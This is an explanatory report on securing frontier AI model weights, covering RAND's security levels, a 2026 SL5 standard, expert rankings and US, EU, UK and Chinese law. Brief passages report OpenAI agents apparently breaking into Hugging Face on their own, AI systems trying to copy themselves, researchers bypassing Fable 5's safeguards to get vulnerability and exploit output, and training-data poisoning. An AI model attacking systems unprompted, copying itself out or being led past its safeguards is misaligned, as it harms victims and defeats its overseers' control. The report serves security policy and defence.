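RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. They had to assume the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

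RAND then showed the experts its provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops. The final scores are a rough average of opinions, leaving out those that RAND rejected because known cases contradicted them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

RAND used these scores to help assign measures to levels. The defence against a method goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them. RAND adjusted the lists in further discussions, but it didn't test whether a company that adopts all the SL4 measures can keep out an intelligence agency.

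The scores also apply to a single attempt. If each operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent operations have a 65% chance of at least one success. According to RAND, the top states can each carry out more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed only about the details of SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, and whether capping outgoing data helps much. RAND's definitions reflect this uncertainty, describing an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

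If RAND's scores for state attackers are wrong, they are probably too low, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The experts agreed overwhelmingly that the next step should be confidential computing, which protects the weights inside a trusted execution environment while the model runs. They agreed on this before the hardware attacks of 2025. Those attacks require physical access, so they matter less to a developer that guards its own building, though a spy on its staff may have that access.

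### The 2026 standard for SL5

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns RAND's top security level into specifications. The non-profit task force includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft contains 43 controls in ten families. It adapts a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST is also preparing its own versions for AI systems.

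The standard assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who have years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft, so it covers more of what regulation depends on than RAND's scale does.

The whole network has no connection to the outside world, and the weights sit in separate enclaves within it. Each enclave has to fit in one facility. The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material, with continuous walls, shielding against radio signals and almost no windows. People enter one at a time through double doors, and no wireless devices are allowed.

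**Hardware.** An AI chip must be able to protect the model even if an attacker controls the server around it. It has to block the server from accessing its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, and run only code with an approved signature. Current chips fall short. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of these protections, and Nvidia's security promises exclude physical attacks.

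**Staff.** The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and it screens employees again every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. The most sensitive jobs also come with restrictions on later employment.

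The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Some of the work has to start years earlier. Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins, and shielding is much easier to build into a new data centre than to add to an old one. The first draft therefore covers only measures with long lead times, and full SL5 would require many more.

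Preparing early lowers the chance that a model is stolen before its developer can secure it. Suppose a model turns out to need SL5, and the developer's existing security leaves a 20% chance of theft each year. If the developer can upgrade in six months, the chance of losing the model before the upgrade is about 11%. If it has to start from nothing and needs three years, the chance is about 49%. The 20% is invented, but the gap is large for any substantial annual risk.

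According to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker, and private companies can't vet employees as thoroughly as a government can. A company would also certify its own buildings, and the task force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance. It probably doesn't for a regulator, because the person who signs the certificate works for the company under inspection.

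The SL5 network also has no public services, which is an even larger limitation. The task force mainly envisions a company that uses its models internally to do much of its AI research. RAND also thought that developers would need more research before they could serve customers with a model protected at SL5. Regulators therefore can't require SL5 for a public chatbot and expect the chatbot to remain available.

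### What developers have now

Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on estimates. In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. The most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, so she talks to many of the people who would know. But she also runs a project that exists because security is too weak, and she offered no measurements.

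The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, agrees in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5. It expects that on the default path developers won't reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research, which is when it thinks they will need it most.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, criticised two companies' security plans. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework contained no specific security commitments even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These criticisms concern commitments, and a company's actual security may be better than it promises.

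Thiergart's estimate is well over a year old, and developers have changed a lot since then. OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet during its autumn 2026 pause, which resembles one part of the SL5 design. But the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic don't suggest that security had been far above her estimate. None is known to have involved stolen weights, so they are only indirect evidence of where developers fall on RAND's scale. SL2 to SL3 still seems a reasonable guess for a typical frontier developer, with a wide margin of error.

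### What experts would fix first

The ranking by Gekker and colleagues (July 2026) helps with the question of what to improve first, though its exact order deserves little weight. The researchers invited 30 people to initial interviews and five took part. At a workshop, 14 experts then rated the importance of proposed projects from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated the effort that each project would take, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

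importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

The table shows some of the results.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats, shared with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Ways to audit the security of AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
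| Specifications for top-tier security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public collection of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The hardware projects closest to SL5 score well on importance but very badly on cost-effectiveness, because they take so much effort and others are already working on them. The low score isn't a reason for developers to skip them, since a public collection of guides, though cheap and useful, won't keep out a foreign intelligence service.

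The importance scores are very sensitive to individual ratings. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so if one of the 14 participants had rated a project 5 instead of 4, its average would have risen by at least 6.4 points. That could have reordered the top five projects, whose scores are less than six points apart.

Some of the authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Two of the three most cost-effective projects, auditing and security testing, are in areas where Irregular sells services. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the authors founded the company and own shares in it. A third author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that monitors AI agents, and permission rules for agents ranked third for importance. However, outside experts gave the scores.

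The same few people also appear across this field. Nevo and Dan Lahav of Irregular worked on both the 2024 RAND study and the 2026 ranking. Vijay Bolina, formerly head of security at Google DeepMind, contributed to both and to the SL5 standard. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

### Why the target moves

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it stops, so the measures needed for a level increase as attackers improve. A developer that leaves its security unchanged can drop from SL3 to SL2. AI models may speed up this decline by giving less capable attackers tools that used to require a large team.

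RAND considers access to many previously unknown software flaws a mark of state attackers, and that access is one reason SL4 requires four independent layers. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart noted that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 to find such a flaw in the Linux kernel, which people had thought was a relatively high bar for a model. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were using unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. Two cases don't establish how quickly this ability is growing or how many criminals have it, but they make it risky to base plans for 2028 on a list of attackers from 2024.

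Models can be dangerous without finding new flaws, because many companies are slow to install fixes for known ones. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical flaws reported over the previous decade. Gekker and colleagues add that AI can help attackers deceive employees on a large scale, and that developers now use AI to write code faster than people can check it.

The same abilities help defenders, since a model that finds flaws for a thief can also find them for the company that wrote the code. The company can then fix them, as OpenAI did during its autumn pause. Nevo cites figures showing that the share of companies using AI in their security systems rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024.

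Nevo still worries that attackers will benefit first, because defenders have to test and approve a new tool before they can use it widely. If both sides find the same flaw on the same day and the defender needs three weeks to write, test and install a fix, the attacker has three weeks to use the flaw, however good the defender's model is. But a frontier developer, unlike most companies, can use its newest model on its own systems before releasing it. If it does so for two months, it can fix the flaw before outsiders have the model that would find it. This works only if the developer makes time for the repairs before launch, and it doesn't protect against bribery or a stolen hard drive.

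### What strict security costs

Strict security slows research. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, engineers can't write and run code interactively in the enclaves that hold the weights, because someone must test and sign every program first. Large data transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media, which the task force admits may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. RAND also ranks security above keeping a service running at SL5, so engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

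Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also says security clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff aren't American citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She still supports SL5, but wants new solutions where the government's methods don't fit.

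Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would also cost tens of billions of dollars, and expects the US government to own them. If each developer had to pay for its own security, the largest would have an advantage, because a $1 billion security programme takes 2% of a $50 billion budget but half of a $2 billion one. A rule requiring SL5 of every developer might therefore leave only a few able to comply.

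Outsiders would also find it harder to examine the models. Under the SL5 standard, an auditor without the highest sensitivity level would need a constant escort in the secure areas, and the company would have to approve the auditor's software before it could run in an enclave. The public would have no direct access. A regulator that demanded this much security without arranging its own access could end up knowing less about the most dangerous models than about ordinary ones.

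Supporters of strict security have a good answer to part of this. RAND recommends a limited interface that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them, and a developer could give auditors a similar interface. The SL5 standard lets researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves. Nevo proposes starting with small secure facilities that run finished models but don't train them. If the government shared these facilities with several developers, smaller companies could use them too.

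Nevo mainly argues that the country should prepare for SL5 without deploying all of it immediately. Developing the tools wouldn't slow AI research, and developers could start using them when a model became dangerous enough. This argument is convincing for research into better chips but less so for buildings, which cost money whether or not anyone uses them. A company would also have to accept the strictest measures just as its model became most valuable, when falling behind a competitor would hurt most. Nevo points out that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear losing ground to competitors. Companies may therefore leave optional measures unused unless a government requires or rewards them.

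The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a company can recover from slow research but not from the theft of its weights. This argument is strongest for a model with dangerous abilities that no other model has. For a model that competitors will match in six months, or whose weights the developer plans to publish, the drawbacks of SL5 would far outweigh its benefits.

### Which rules need which level

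The table below assigns rules to RAND's security levels, which RAND itself doesn't do. The assignments are inferred from RAND's classes of attacker and from how much each rule depends on secure systems. The table also applies RAND's scale to tampering, which the scale wasn't designed to measure.

| Rule | Level probably needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and bans on particular uses | SL2 | Courts and inspectors have other evidence |
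| Required safeguards on a model with no unusual dangerous abilities | SL2 to SL3 | A thief gains little that isn't available elsewhere |
| Data protection | SL3 | Criminals and employees are the main concern for most personal data |
| Notification and incident reporting | SL3, with some records kept outside the company | The company may have more reason than an intruder to falsify them |
| Tests before release | SL3, or SL5 if a leading state might plant a backdoor | A test can miss hidden behaviour |
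| Safeguards, limits on users and shutdown powers for a uniquely dangerous model | SL3 against criminals and terrorists, SL5 against leading states | A stolen copy runs outside all these controls |
| A treaty that requires monitoring of every copy of a model | SL5 | The most capable states may try to steal it |

If Thiergart's estimate still roughly holds, most of the rules that need SL3 are within reach of a serious developer, although some developers still need to improve their security. SL3 would also keep a dangerous model from most terrorists and criminals, unless a state stole it and passed it on. The security for rules that need SL5 won't exist before 2028, even if the task force meets its target. Until then, a government that wants to keep a uniquely dangerous model from leading states can't rely on the developer's security. It could require measures that still work after a theft,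 such as filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or it could tell developers to wait before training such a model.

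## What the law requires of AI developers' security

Most of the main AI laws require "adequate" or "appropriate" security, or require developers to publish a plan and follow it. None requires a particular security level. The laws differ in what a developer must protect, which breaches it must report, and whether anyone outside the company checks.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two main provisions on security. Article 15 covers *high-risk systems*, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants or controlling medical devices. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models.

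The European Commission's *Article 15* is more detailed. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned training data, tampered components that someone else trained, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. So a company that builds hiring software on a downloaded model may have to check that model for backdoors. The words "where appropriate" leave open how thorough the check must be, and Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest that questioning the model wouldn't be enough.

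The EU AI Act's phrase "third parties" fits a hacker better than an employee with valid access. Technical standards are supposed to make the Act's duties more precise. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects and tries to connect the Act's legal terms with those of machine-learning research. Companies that sell hiring software assess their own compliance, while many medical devices need approval from an outside body.

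Companies don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. An amending law moved the deadline for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (*Article 55*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

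The Act doesn't define "adequate". Its preamble, which isn't binding, mentions theft, leaks and the circumvention of safety measures, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Read with the preamble, Article 55 could cover all three risks: extracted information, altered data and disabled protections.

A developer can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires each company that signs to name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level. The final text doesn't name a level, but the attackers it lists are roughly those that SL3 covers. The list doesn't include states, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects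 them.

The code also requires companies to keep a register of all copies of unreleased weights, limit access to them, and protect against insiders, including AI systems that try to copy themselves. After a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, the company must send a first report within five days.

Because the code focuses on theft, its security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing an exempt model, but the exemption doesn't make sense for tampering, because a backdoor planted in the model can still harm a bank that uses it. More models will become exempt as open-weight models improve. The law itself contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still ask whether the developer protected the model adequately.

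### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most influential wording in the United States. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer with a weak plan can therefore comply with the law if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out.

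Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, their theft or modification, and loss of control over the model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model without hurting anyone, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California. The same condition helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, apparently wasn't reportable.

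SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of whether a developer follows its framework. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's SB 53. It would have covered theft of model weights and critical failures of technical or administrative controls whenever these were evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor brought the text much closer to SB 53. The dropped wording would have directly covered a broken filter or a disabled log, which few AI laws do.

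Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill discussed below lists SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related laws on frontier safety.

### Federal orders and a voluntary accord

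The federal government once required developers to report more about their security than any of these states does. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations tell the government how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers and how they protected the weights. The order covered both tampering and theft but set no minimum standard. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that President Trump's administration revoked the order on its first day in office.

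In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licences to send advanced chips, and the weights of the most capable closed models, to much of the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a Commerce interim rule of 16 November 2026 on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

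On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that deals mainly with models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified test and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says that this access is subject to protections against hackers and insiders. The scheme is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order's text rules out using it to create mandatory licensing.

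The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary too. The Associated Press describes it as a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor could still make a difference if the company gives it real access and publishes the auditor's findings.

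### The order on Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary scheme, the government restricted two models by force of law: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners working on cyber defence.

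Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received the order to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic said at the time that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence.

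The government hasn't published the order, so its legal basis is uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used this power fairly often against chip sales to China, but before this order it had never used it to keep a product from every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States.

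Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the remaining controls.

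*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

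Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards as users, and that was enough for the government to have the model withdrawn, even though nobody had stolen the weights, altered the training data or broken into a server. No law specified how well a safeguard had to work, so Anthropic couldn't know in advance which flaws would lead to a recall. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the flaw look small. Its complaint about the procedure is more convincing than its assessment of the risk, because outsiders can confirm that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

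Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would consider how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale would give officials a reason to ignore minor flaws. But these companies would be scoring flaws in their own or their business partners' products, so a government would need to check the scores.

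### Two bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace this improvised approach with a federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It borrows much of California's wording but drops the condition that someone must die or be injured. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any theft or modification of them, would be a reportable incident. So would a loss of control over the model, which probably describes the attack on Hugging Face.

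The duties increase with a developer's size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework that covers how it protects nonpublic weights, and pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the safeguards were good enough, while the audit would only check whether the developer followed its own framework.

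The bill has weaknesses. Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Ansari estimates, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵ in two years, so an equally dangerous model would be exempt. The bill also might not cover poisoned training data. The developer itself changes the weights when it trains on the poisoned data, so a court might not call this an unauthorised modification.

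The bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. No federal official could restrict a model on this ground in any other way, so an order like the one on Fable 5 would need written reasons unless the government relied on a different ground, such as ordinary export policy.

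The bill, which would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, has an uncertain future. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would instead let stricter state laws survive, though the full text hadn't appeared ten days later. She may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

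The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it applies to systems offered to other people and to incidents outside structured testing, and the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

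### Britain and China

Britain has advice for AI developers but no security law specifically for frontier models. Its voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles that cover the whole life of a system, including training data, suppliers and disposal. The code is broader than SB 53 because it covers tampering as well as theft. The government can't fine anyone for ignoring the code, but it became the basis for a European technical standard that buyers can write into contracts.

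China has binding rules, but much of the "security" they cover concerns the content of a model's answers. Under its standard for public chatbots, a developer samples each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. This keeps out a website full of banned material but does little against a deliberate attack, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, far less than 5% of the data. Chinese chatbot developers also have to submit a security assessment to the authorities before launch, so the government takes part in the check earlier than in the United States.

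### Which risks the laws cover

The table shows whether the main rules and bills cover each of the three risks. "Partly" means that the text covers only some cases of the risk, or can be read to cover it.

| Rule | Theft of weights | Altered data or models | Disabled controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 15 (high-risk systems) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Often the company itself |
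| EU Article 55 and the code | Yes | Partly | Partly | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | Yes, but reportable only after death or injury | Weights only | Only if the model deceives its developer | State officials, without a required audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Weights only | Mostly the same case as in SB 53 | Officials, auditors and, for the largest developers, a verification organisation |
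| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No | No | The off switch | Homeland Security |
| UK code (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Partly | The company, or its customers |

The law covers theft most clearly. Its largest gap concerns safeguards that are separate from the model's weights, such as a filter that blocks weapons requests. If an employee in California turned off that filter for a week and nobody was hurt, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report it, because the weights would be unchanged and still in the company's possession. The company might have broken a promise in its published framework, but officials would have to find out some other way.

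The records that prove compliance are also vulnerable to tampering. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to send fingerprints of its logs to an outsider, or to store the logs where its own staff can't edit them. Auditors under the FRONTIER Act could ask for this, since the bill requires them to use accepted practices. A legislature could close most of the gap by defining a reportable incident to include any unauthorised change lasting more than an hour to a required safeguard or its records. Some time limit is needed because filters also fail for ordinary reasons, and a regulator can't read thousands of reports about brief faults.

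### Four ways to enforce security

A better definition helps only if companies follow it. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) looks for lessons in how the United States enforces security in other industries. It examines rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, defence contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards, and draws on interviews with 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. It concludes that a system for enforcing security needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Compliance suffered where one of these was weak.

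Mitch and colleagues then proposed four models for AI and rated them. They based the ratings on judgement, since nobody has tried the models on frontier developers.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
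| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

**Government enforcement** is the only one of the four models that doesn't depend on a developer's consent. It would apply to every developer of high-risk AI models. Inspectors could visit, government hackers could test the defences, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues think it offers the best chance of protection against attacks by states. The case against it is that strict rules could slow research, favour large companies and help foreign competitors that don't face them.

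It would also need a regulator with enough technical staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, still had no statutory basis in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Inspections can matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose a developer saves *C* by skipping a security measure, is caught with probability *q*, and then pays a penalty *F*. A developer that considered only money would comply when *q·F* is greater than *C*. With invented figures of $20 million for *C* and 10% for *q*, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. SB 53's maximum is far lower, at $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation would have to last more than 200 days. If a yearly audit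 raised *q* to 80%, about 25 days would be enough.

**Authorisation for federal use** would allow agencies to buy AI only from developers who meet a security standard, as is already the case for cloud services. The requirements would be stricter for more sensitive uses. The government could introduce this through its purchasing rules, without a new law, and companies that didn't want federal customers could ignore it. That is also its main weakness, because the developer of a dangerous model could do the same. The standard might also protect the version that agencies use while leaving the developer's internal copies of the same weights less secure.

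**Industry certification** would resemble the payment card system, in which companies write the security requirements. An outside auditor would check each member, and the industry body could publicly withdraw a certificate. Engineers who run these systems know which measures work, and companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped write them. But members would have a reason to keep the standard easy to meet, and a developer that left would lose only some reputation. Certification seems better suited to preventing ordinary break-ins, which also hurt the company, than to preventing false compliance records, which may benefit it.

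**Self-regulation** leaves each company to choose its own measures. The government can help by sharing intelligence about attackers, testing companies' defences and vetting their staff. Some of this help is available only from governments, since only they know about most secret operations by other states. This approach costs developers little and can start immediately, and the largest developers have the money and skill to do a lot by themselves. The argument against relying on self-regulation is the pressure from competitors that Nevo describes. The June order and the September accord both mainly follow this model, although the accord's outside auditor is a step towards certification.

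Governments can combine these approaches. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would set minimum requirements and private firms would do much of the checking, so the government would not have to hire hundreds of specialists. The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient to keep the client. The bill forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and lets officials revoke an auditor's licence if it loses its independence or the AI models it approved turn out to be unsafe. A regulator could further reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.
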